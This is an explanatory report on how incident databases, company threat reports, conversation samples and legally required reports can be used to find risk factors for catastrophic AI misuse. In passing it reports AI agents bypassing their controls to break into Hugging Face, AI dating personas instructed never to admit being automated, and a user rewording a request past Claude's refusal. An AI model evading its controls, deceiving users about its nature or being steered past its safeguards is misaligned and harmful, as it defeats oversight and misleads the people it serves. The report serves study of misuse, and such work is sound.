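# Using records of AI misuse to find what could lead to catastrophic harm

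## What it means to look for causes of catastrophe in misuse records

People misuse AI systems to commit fraud, hack, spread propaganda and occasionally seek help with dangerous biology or chemistry. Journalists, AI companies, security firms and governments record some of these cases. Researchers increasingly use these records to look for risk factors, which are conditions associated with more frequent or more severe harm, hoping to learn what could turn ordinary misuse into a catastrophe.

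Misuse records do not contain the catastrophe whose causes researchers are looking for. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, cites a news-based monitor that counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. The report found strong evidence of fraud and cyberattacks but little real-world evidence on catastrophic risks, where the evidence came mostly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgment. Researchers still draw inferences about such risks. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about an attack that has not happened. Such work assumes that some of the conditions for a very bad case are already visible in smaller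 ones.

### Misuse, incidents, hazards and near misses

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, distinguishes it from malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, and from systemic risks, which come from wide deployment across society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) notes that a misused system may work exactly as its makers intended. Misuse depends on human intent, so a self-driving car crash is an accident. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was not misuse either, because OpenAI's agents bypassed their controls and no person told them to attack it.

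The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) makes a second distinction, between actual and possible harm. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that also runs the monitor behind the counts above.) If the development or use of an AI system leads to actual harm, the event is an AI incident. If it could plausibly lead to harm, it is an AI hazard. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the same harms under both terms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI system's contribution may be indirect. The monitor counts incidents and hazards together, so not all of its 4,600 entries involve actual harm. It also includes malfunctions, which an analyst of misuse has to remove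 first.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but failed or was stopped. It is narrower than a hazard, which can be just a dangerous circumstance, because a near miss in misuse requires an attempt. A possible example is from late August 2026, when Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism. Much of the case is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the AI mattered. Safety-critical industries have long experience with near misses, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of their reporting schemes. The harm in a near miss is hypothetical, so any severity an analyst assigns to it is an estimate of what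 would have happened.

### How much harm makes a catastrophe

Severity is how much harm a case did, measured on a stated scale, and the same case can rank very differently on different scales. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Harm is "substantial" if it causes 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" from 100 up to a million deaths, and catastrophic above that. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore rank two levels below catastrophic. The same attack would exceed the threshold for catastrophe in *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on the most advanced AI models.

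Lawmakers, companies and academics have set very different thresholds for catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act began with a threshold of 100 people, but its amended version matches California's, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley. OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with such laws, uses a figure close to California's, while its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own policy on the gravest risks, uses a far higher one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets a higher threshold still.

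| Source of the threshold | Harm to people | Financial harm |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* ("severe harm") | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |
| Chin | Several million deaths, as an example | None given |
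| Grey and Segerie | About 10% of the world's population affected | None given |

The number of people differs by a factor of more than ten million between the first and last rows, though Grey and Segerie count people affected, not just people killed. A finding that some condition "raises catastrophic risk" means little unless its author says which row applies.

California's law also counts a cyberattack or theft only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a gang directed an AI system step by step through a $2 billion theft, that would clearly be misuse, but it would fall outside this clause. The harm must also come from a single incident. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that estimates of cybercrime usually combine a whole year's losses. They cite the FBI's 2024 figures of $16.6 billion in reported losses from 859,532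 complaints, whether or not AI was involved. That total is more than sixteen times California's threshold, but the average complaint is about $19,000, so the losses in a record can exceed the threshold in total even if no single incident does.

### Three meanings of "risk factor"

Writers use "risk factor" as loosely as they use "catastrophic". Chin quotes a definition that covers threat, vulnerability, impact, likelihood and predisposing conditions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), risk factors are the quantities that make up a harm estimate, such as an attacker's chance of success and the resulting damage. For work with records, the useful distinction is between correlates, causes and preconditions.

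A correlate of severity is a condition that appears more often in the worse cases. Suppose the costliest AI-assisted hacks were also the ones in which investigators had named the AI model. (*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of 289 reported attacks, names a model for 119 of them.) The naming would be a correlate, but acting on it would prevent no harm, because large losses bring in thorough investigators.

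A cause is a condition that would change the harm if somebody altered it and left everything else alone. Anterola and colleagues treat the way a company releases a model as a cause. They estimate the yearly harm from one route of attack as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and then multiply by an exposure factor. Access through a company's public service has a factor of 1, and access for approved users only has a lower one. For a model that anyone can download the factor can exceed 1, since a downloader can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. That is a causal claim with a mechanism behind it. The numbers are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions, so the size of the effect is still open.

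A precondition is something without which the scenario cannot happen. For example, nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which OpenAI lists among the physical barriers to such a project. If every step of an attack must succeed, the attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of the steps, each calculated assuming the earlier ones succeeded. If any of those chances is zero, so is the product. When an attacker has several ways to complete a step, no single one is a precondition. If a phishing email gets an intruder in with probability 0.3 and a software flaw does so, independently, with probability 0.2, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44. A perfect defence against phishing only lowers that chance to 0.2.

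Comparing cases shows the difference. Every online intrusion needs a network connection, so although the connection is essential, it cannot distinguish severe intrusions from minor ones. Worse, a condition that only a catastrophe requires may be absent from every recorded case, and then comparing those cases will not reveal it. Correlates are the easiest of the three to extract from a database but the least useful for deciding what to block.

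### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Records are only one kind of evidence about misuse. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes three stages of evidence about whether an AI system X can be put to a malicious use Y. At the plausibility stage, researchers test whether X can do Y at all, even once. At the performance stage, they measure how well X does Y, how reliably, and at what cost. Records belong to the third stage, observed use, which is evidence of whether people in the real world use X for Y.

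Plausibility testing mostly means red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, often before the company releases the system. Testers who succeed show that X can do Y, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt, extra tools or further training might bring out an ability they missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They cite a paper in which putting "Take a deep breath" before a task improved a model's results.

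Performance tests assess how useful AI is to an attacker. They should measure uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with AI than with whatever they would otherwise have used. Goldstein and Sastry give an example of a study that did not measure it. In a June 2023 preprint, researchers reported that MIT students had got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Policymakers and the press took notice, but the exercise did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, and later studies that did measure uplift had less clear-cut results. Experiments outside the laboratory can come closer to real conditions. Kreps and Kriner, two political scientists, sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 US state legislators, whose offices answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often. Ethics limits such experiments, since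 researchers cannot give a propaganda agency a new model or release a pathogen to see what happens.

In both kinds of test, the researcher picks the malicious use and guesses who would attempt it. Such guesses have been wrong before. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Goldstein and Sastry imagine a similar surprise with AI, in which testers prepare for terrorists who want a novel chemical weapon, while the terrorists use the model to plan the timing and location of a conventional attack. Reports from the field suggest that actual use can be broad. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that the jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its day-to-day operations as well as in combat.

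Better testing cannot replace records of how people use a model. Whether someone misuses a model depends on their aims, the other tools available to them and the effort required, and a test of the model measures at most part of this. Only records of use include what people chose to do. Goldstein and Sastry suggest examining the application (what exactly the person used the system for), the actor and the frequency in each case.

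Observed use can also mislead, because many misusers go undetected and they may differ from the ones who get caught. People may also use the next model in ways they never tried with this one. The framework concerns the likelihood of misuse, and in a summary for CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Goldstein did the work, the two researchers leave severity to others. Records are even more limited for catastrophe, since nobody has observed a catastrophic use. They can show the early stages, including who tried, what they wanted from the model and where they got stuck, but analysts have to rely on tests and judgment for the later ones.

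### Six conditions and four claims

Six conditions are worth looking for in any case of misuse:

- the actor, who may be a lone fraudster, a criminal group or a state (investigators sometimes trace an attack to a computer and never to the person using it)
- intent, since someone who wants a steady income from fraud is not trying to kill thousands
- skill, meaning what the actor could already do without AI
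- access to a model, including whether the actor used a company's service or downloaded the model and ran it privately
- safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring and account bans, and whether the actor got past them
- exposure of the target: how easily an attacker can reach it, and how much breaks if the attack works.

Exposure belongs on the list because the same technical failure can be negligible in one sector and catastrophic in another, as Saeri and colleagues observe. Their panel judged information, finance and national security to be the most vulnerable sectors.

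Any of the six conditions can be a correlate, a cause or a precondition, depending on the scenario, and AI may change a condition's role, most obviously that of skill. Grey and Segerie argue that one motivated person with AI could potentially do what used to take a team of experts. Skill would then be an advantage but no longer a precondition. Records often lack the details needed to test this idea. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a specialist workshop, historical data often show that an incident occurred but not which tools or AI capabilities played a part.

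How much detail an analyst needs depends on the claim. The easiest claim to support is that a kind of misuse exists, which takes only one well-documented case. For instance, the FBI has recorded messaging campaigns since April 2025 in which attackers use AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials. Showing how a kind of misuse works is harder. The FBI's account helps with this too, because it describes how the attackers build trust before going after accounts, sensitive information or money.

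It is even harder to determine how common the practice is. That requires a denominator, such as all attempts or all users, and a reporting rate, the share of real cases that end up in a record. The World Internet Conference warns that an increase in its own counts does not mean an equal rise in actual incidents, because news coverage and collection methods change too.

The hardest thing to establish from misuse records is how bad the harm could get. Even many records of ordinary voice fraud can't establish what would happen if an impersonator reached an official who controls something vital. If the harms have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events make up much of the total, an analyst should expect to see a long run of small losses before a large one.

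## Which records exist and how a case gets into them

Who compiled a record affects which of these claims an analyst can support. Evidence of AI misuse comes mainly from public databases of news stories, AI companies' threat reports, samples of users' conversations and legally required reports. The people who notice a case, write it up and decide whether to include it differ from source to source.

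### Public databases

In March 2026, someone reportedly used an AI-generated voice to impersonate a Washington man's daughter in a $13,000 extortion scam. The case is number 1482 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes, in order, the six filters a case must pass through to get there. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record that survives and get it to someone who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident.

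In fraud cases, the hard part is often recognising that AI was used. A frightened parent on the phone can't easily tell a cloned voice from a good mimic, and the AIID's editors described the AI-generated voice in the title of entry 1482 as "purported". The cases most likely to pass all six filters are sudden, dramatic and in English, with a victim who speaks up. Terrorism cases are less likely to pass because governments suppress some of them for national security, and an analyst of catastrophic harm would especially want those cases.

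The AIID depends on people to send in reports. By spring 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, mostly after coming across an article about an incident. Human editors then group the reports into incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,618. At least a dozen concern Kosovo, because Atherton had searched for older cases there that the international press had ignored. The database gained 109 entries in the previous three months, when Atherton was searching news from the wider Balkans. The increase is therefore not evidence that AI did more harm.

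The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also selects its cases by hand. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025) uses software. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models label each cluster as an incident, a hazard or neither. The software works through the news in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later can be counted as a second event, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. By the end of September 2026, the monitor listed about 17,991 incidents and hazards.

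Many of the hazards involve no misuse. In September 2026 they included a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. The label also covers what may have been a near miss in Argentina, where a 15-year-old used ChatGPT to plan a possible school attack before an FBI alert led police to the teenager's home.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) did much of this cleaning when they merged all three databases. Removing the hazards and grouping duplicate reports left them with 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872 of these. The OECD monitor supplied the other 6,129, about a third of the roughly 17,000 entries it held that month. A language model coded the incidents, and on a test set of 100 it agreed closely with a human coder (a Cohen's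 kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Malicious actors and misuse account for 3,828 of the 9,001 incidents, or 43%. Most of these incidents are probably fraud. In MIT's charts of the AIID, malicious actors are the largest category, and the vast majority of their cases are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The most common purpose of the AI systems in those charts is making deepfake videos. Atherton's latest batch has 27 entries on scams, 25 on political influence, and 11 in a group that combines cyberattacks with malfunctioning AI agents. None of the batch's ten groups is about biological or chemical weapons.

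These entries often lack the details needed to search for risk factors. For 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues could not identify any organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system, so an analyst can hardly tell which safeguards the actor faced. The actor's own account is usually missing too. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on the same three databases and found that every case had come through a third party, such as a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform. News reports about a fraudster's skill or intent are also second-hand, unless the fraudster has confessed.

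Entries also vary widely in how much harm they represent. The OECD monitor has a single entry for a Taiwanese syndicate that used AI voice-changing and deepfakes to defraud more than 20,000 people of over NT$900 million (around US$30 million). Simply counting entries gives that case the same weight as the $13,000 phone call.

Cases can take a long time to enter a database. For incidents where Allmendinger and colleagues had both the date the harm began and the date recorded in a database, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI risks, describes two opposing biases in the AIID. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, but as AI becomes routine, a single incident attracts less coverage. The proposal's guess is that underreporting has the larger effect.

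Companies seldom report the cases themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the incidents with filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator to which listed companies must disclose important risks. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the event. The companies had reported 33 of those incidents, or 1.7%.

That figure is weaker evidence about misuse than it looks. Misuse makes up only 8% of the 1,901 matched incidents, partly because so many misuse cases name no company. The sample also leaves out firms that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Filings are also written for investors. The victims of deepfake scam advertisements on a social network bear the loss, so the platform may have little financial reason to mention the scam in its filing.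 The 1.7% therefore shows how rarely listed companies tell investors about an incident, and they may still describe misuse elsewhere.

### Companies' threat reports

AI companies publish misuse cases mainly in threat reports. A case usually begins inside the company's service, where automated filters called classifiers check users' requests and staff investigate suspicious ones. In one case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models. Anthropic banned the accounts, informed other AI companies and governments, and later published the case.

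An outsider could not have reconstructed most of this. The advantage is even clearer in Anthropic's account of a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. About three in four of the attractive strangers shown to users were AI personas. Anthropic could read the studio's hidden instructions, which told the personas never to admit they were automated. It could also measure the traffic. In two weeks, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

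Company logs also contain evidence about access and safeguards that news stories rarely include. Anthropic can see whether an account came through a reseller or used a stolen key, what the model refused, and what the user tried next. In one surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security services, but the user got usable guidance by rewording the request. The order of events helps identify causes by showing which safeguard failed and how the user got past it.

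Anthropic's staff then choose what to publish. The September 2026 report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and it warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones found so far. If half the cyber cases in such a report involved governments, an analyst could infer that the investigators found those cases remarkable, but not that governments commit half of AI-assisted hacking.

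OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is also a set of case studies. Google publishes similar reports through its Threat Intelligence Group, which also tracks hackers outside Google's AI products. OpenAI's report stresses that people who misuse AI typically combine it with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use different AI models at different stages. Each company therefore sees only part of many operations. The dating-app studio used one company's model for conversation and others for images and for suggesting replies to its human workers. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant but could not see or stop the platform.

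Threat reports often leave out the harm. Anthropic counted the dating apps' messages but gave no figure for what the users lost. An AI company can see what someone asked for, but the losses turn up later in bank, hospital or police records. News stories about scams usually include the loss but little about the model. An analyst who wants to relate the severity of harm to a model's safeguards therefore needs both kinds of record for the same case, and rarely has them.

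A case that appears in both kinds of record may still have only one source, and the second entry then adds a citation but no new evidence. The OECD monitor turned news coverage of Anthropic's September report into two separate incidents. According to its automatic summary of one, Anthropic blocked attempts by "bad actors", including scientists, to develop biological weapons. But Anthropic's own account does not assert that the scientists intended harm, and in three of its five biological cases the classifiers did not stop the work. The AIID likewise lists, as entry 1395, Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese AI companies copied Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts.

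### How far outsiders can check a threat report

The main criticism of threat reports is that the company publishing them controls the evidence and has a stake in the conclusions. In its September report, Anthropic accuses competitors of copying its models. It also argues for restricting advanced biological capabilities to approved users, a policy it would administer for its own models. And it says that, apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse described involved Claude Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models. All of this may be true, but outsiders cannot check it because they do not have the conversations.

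The number of cases also depends on the company's effort to find them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that companies find more misuse when they spend more on detection, and that their criteria for reporting it may change. Their figures also include harms they prevented, so a rising count could mean more misuse or better policing.

Threat reports can also contain errors that do damage. AIID entry 1587 concerns an AI-assisted report by Koi Security, a security firm, that allegedly led to the blocking of domains belonging to a business called MeetingTV.

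One reply to the criticism is that companies share indicators, technical traces that others can look for on their own systems. For the dating apps, Anthropic published domain names, a server address and the identifiers of two mobile apps. Anyone can check whether those existed and what they did. Another is that other organisations sometimes report the same activity. In July 2026 Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later Anthropic attributed the use of this method to a Russian espionage group that it had caught using Claude.

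Both replies help show that an operation was real, but they are much less useful for showing what AI contributed. A domain name can confirm that a scam network existed without revealing who or what wrote its messages, and Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of the method more than its account of Claude's role. Uplift is even harder to check. Anthropic tries to judge how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparable group of attackers working without AI. Outsiders can check even less in the biological cases. Anthropic withheld the institutions, countries, organisms and techniques because the details could help others and naming the scientists could put them in danger.

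Anthropic's reports of its own failures deserve more trust than its reports of success, because a company that wanted only to advertise its safety work would have had little reason to include the failures. It reports that the operator of the covert research platform regained access within days of being banned, and that its own safeguards missed or gave way to several surveillance requests.

Companies also bias the records through what they choose to write about. McGregor (2026) explains in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that they rarely share incidents because anyone suing over a product has to establish a harm, and a company that keeps a frank record of harms may have to hand it to the plaintiff's lawyers. McGregor, who founded the AIID, argues that the firms best able to understand AI failures are therefore the most reluctant to document them. Threat reports probably carry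 less of this risk, since in them the company blames an outsider it has banned. If so, published cases will tend to involve determined adversaries, and will less often involve ordinary users who did harm because the product made it easy.

### Samples of conversations and counts of bans

A random sample of conversations could show how common misuse is, because it would supply the denominator that databases and threat reports lack, the total number of conversations examined. If 40 of 100,000 sampled conversations involved fraud, the estimated rate would be 0.04%, regardless of press coverage. Privacy is the obstacle to such sampling, and Anthropic introduced a tool called Clio in 2024 to address it. Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations and group similar ones, so that staff can study the groups without reading the conversations. It can reveal misuse that nobody had thought to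 search for, including coordinated accounts whose individual requests look harmless.

Some companies have published rates for other sensitive topics. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A similar figure for fraud, published with its method, would be better evidence of how common AI-assisted fraud is than more case studies.

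Even a large random sample, however, is little help in finding the rarest misuse. Suppose one conversation in ten million is a serious attempt to get help with a dangerous pathogen. A random sample of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no such attempts, because (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.90. Yet if the service handled a billion conversations a week, there would be about 100 attempts each week. Companies therefore use targeted filters to search for severe misuse, and the cases those filters catch are not a random sample.

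Reviewers who judge conversations one at a time may also underestimate misuse, as they would have in two of the cases. In the dating-app case, the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the payments. In the other, an actor buying goods for Russia's defence industry asked about prices and suppliers, and each request was unremarkable. Some business customers also have contracts under which the AI company does not keep their conversations, and the developers of the covert research platform used such an arrangement to hide content.

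Anthropic's September report describes a search that falls between a sample and an investigation. Staff examined 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could have had harmful uses. The search is more informative than a selection of alarming cases because it covered a stated period and included innocent work. But the figure of 35 is not a rate of misuse, since it counts all the research efforts found and most were harmless.

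Counts of banned accounts are much larger and easier to misread. Anthropic's transparency page (2026) reports 11.4 million bans for January to June 2026. The January 2026 edition listed 1.45 million for the previous six months, and the August 2025 edition listed 690,000 for the six months before that, so bans grew more than sixteenfold in a year. But the August 2025 edition attributed bans to violations of the company's usage policy, while the latest edition also mentions violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries may use Claude. Part of the increase may therefore have nothing to do with fraud, hacking or propaganda.

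The number of bans also doesn't show how many people misused the service. Anthropic found that the Chinese company Moonshot had used a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, while a single account run by a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some bans are mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans after 398,000 appeals. The page doesn't give the total number of accounts, so readers can't calculate the rate of bans per user.

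### Reports that the law requires

Mandatory reports could avoid some of these problems, because a company would have to submit even dull or unflattering cases. So far the laws are narrow. The EU AI Act requires organisations that provide or deploy "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. If the Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, its provider reports to the EU's AI Office instead. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that deceive their users, gives the deadlines as 2 to 15 days.

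These reports can start an investigation, but no authority has to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Providers and deployers also can't report incidents they don't know about. If a fraudster runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the model's maker may never find out.

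California's SB 53 requires a handful of developers to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties from 2027. Neither law makes these reports public, although the California office is due to produce an anonymised annual summary from 2027. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports or encouraged voluntary ones.

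High thresholds also limit what researchers could learn from such reports if they were published, because there would be no minor cases to compare with the most serious ones. For example, a fraud that cost a family $13,000 would not qualify for a report in California.

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. This older system shows that a broader duty to report can produce regular figures, though they need careful reading. Anthropic sent the center 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from software that matches uploaded files against known images, so the total mostly reflects people uploading existing material and is not a count of images made with AI.

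McGregor recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they have collected reports of software flaws for decades and companies resist such reporting less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as misuse, hazard and incident and set out steps toward federal reporting. McGregor writes that the infrastructure for collecting and distributing such data at scale does not yet exist.

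### Matching records to claims

The table assumes that the analyst has only one kind of record.

| Record | Does this misuse exist? | How does it work? | How common is it? | How bad could it get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public databases | Yes, if good evidence shows that AI played a part | Partly, as the model and safeguards are often unknown | No, since counts follow news coverage and editors' searches | They show the worst harm reported so far |
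| Threat reports | Yes, especially with indicators or a second source | Often in detail, but the company alone judges uplift | No, since companies pick notable cases | They show what some actors attempted, seldom the final harm |
| Samples of conversations | Yes, if the misuse is visible in the sample | Partly, as an operation may span many conversations | Yes, for frequent misuse on one service | No, since the gravest attempts are usually too rare to appear |
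| Mandatory reports | Yes, for authorities, but rarely for the public | Possibly, if an authority investigates and publishes | No, since minor cases fall below the thresholds | They could document a catastrophe after it happened |

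## How missing cases distort what the records show

None of these records contains every case of misuse. The gaps make it hard to tell whether misuse is growing. They can also make a condition look like a risk factor for severe harm when it only makes people easier to catch.

### Why a count is not a rate

The number of cases in a record depends on three quantities:

recorded cases = real cases × reporting rate

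real cases = amount of use × harm per use

Suppose a database gains 100 voice-cloning scams one year and 200 the next. People may have used voice-cloning tools twice as much, each use may have done twice the harm, or journalists may have become twice as likely to cover a scam. The count can double even if the tools become safer. For example, it doubles if use triples, the reporting rate rises by a third, and harm per use halves (3 × 4/3 × 1/2 = 2).

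Mengesha and colleagues estimated use and harm per use separately for chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, which is a harm but not misuse. They combined OpenAI's published rates with estimates of user numbers. By their estimate, US users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses therefore rose to about 1.7 times its 2024 level, while their share of these conversations fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbot. After allowing for uncertainties like this, the researchers found only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per use fell.

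News-based counts gave a very different impression. The researchers found 8 matching entries in the OECD monitor for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the trend, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

The same method mostly failed for misuse. It requires a measure of how often people are exposed to a harm, but attackers don't disclose their attempts and victims rarely report failed ones. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify it for voice-clone fraud only by using a broad population as the denominator, although they needed the number of people scammers had targeted.

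### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Public-health agencies have long worked with incomplete counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic they could not wait for precise figures, so they judged which phase an outbreak had reached and matched their response to it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapted this approach to AI. They define six phases for a type of incident:

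1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded a case, possibly because nobody could detect one.
2. Rare occurrence: cases appear sporadically, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use, and effective controls are not yet in place.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
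6. Rare, mitigated: cases are infrequent and mild because the controls work.

A type of incident can also return to an earlier phase, such as when a control stops working. The phases are meant to guide policy. A rare harm may need only monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one needs immediate investigation.

To test whether incident records can identify the phase, the researchers needed a harm whose true frequency was known, so they chose crashes of self-driving cars. These are accidents and not misuse, but California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days and the miles driven each year. The researchers applied the same classification rules to the state's collision reports and to the news-based AIID for the 85 months ending in February 2025.

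The two monthly counts hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing two months for slow press coverage raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

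A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the news-based phases were almost useless as a guide to the official ones.

Much of the disagreement came from the 46 of 85 months in which the AIID had no incident. Those months fell into the first phase, and the state's data never did, so the two could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance.

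In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Cruise collisions reported to the state, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. But measured risk for self-driving cars in the AIID data rose slightly, because press coverage had surged. An analyst with only the news reports might have concluded that the suspension had failed.

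The study did not measure how completely news reports cover the worst crashes, which limits its use for work on catastrophe. California collects reports of every collision, however minor, while journalists choose the crashes that seem important, so news reports could be a poor guide to the number of collisions and still include nearly every death. News counts are probably an even worse guide to how common AI misuse is than to the number of collisions, because crashes happen in public and involve a company that investigators can identify, whereas fraudsters try to stay hidden.

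### What expert reading recovered

The researchers then tried using knowledge of the industry to interpret the AIID reports. They excluded Tesla incidents, because a human driver was supervising those cars, and focused on California. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents would mostly reflect how far the cars drove. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that marked Cruise's expansion, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023.

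According to Abraham and colleagues, this reading recovered two of the most important breaks in the state's data. The match is approximate, since the nearest breaks their algorithm had found in that data were in December 2021 and August 2023. The same team had analysed the data, so experts who had not seen the answer might do worse. And the reading identified changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

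For deepfakes, the researchers had no official count to compare with the 296 AIID incidents they analysed from March 2017 to September 2025. They improvised a measure of use from the number of stars, a kind of public bookmark, that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They gave older stars less weight, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for media attention.

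The adjusted series shifted upwards in March 2022, although the raw counts did not surge until 2023. It then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for 43 months. The shift remained when the researchers changed settings such as how quickly old stars lost weight. The pattern is therefore robust, but its meaning is uncertain because starring a tool is not the same as using it. From February to September 2025 the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet adjusted risk was back near its long-run average, because the measure of use had grown so much. Each use may have become less harmful, or the number of stars may have grown faster than real use.

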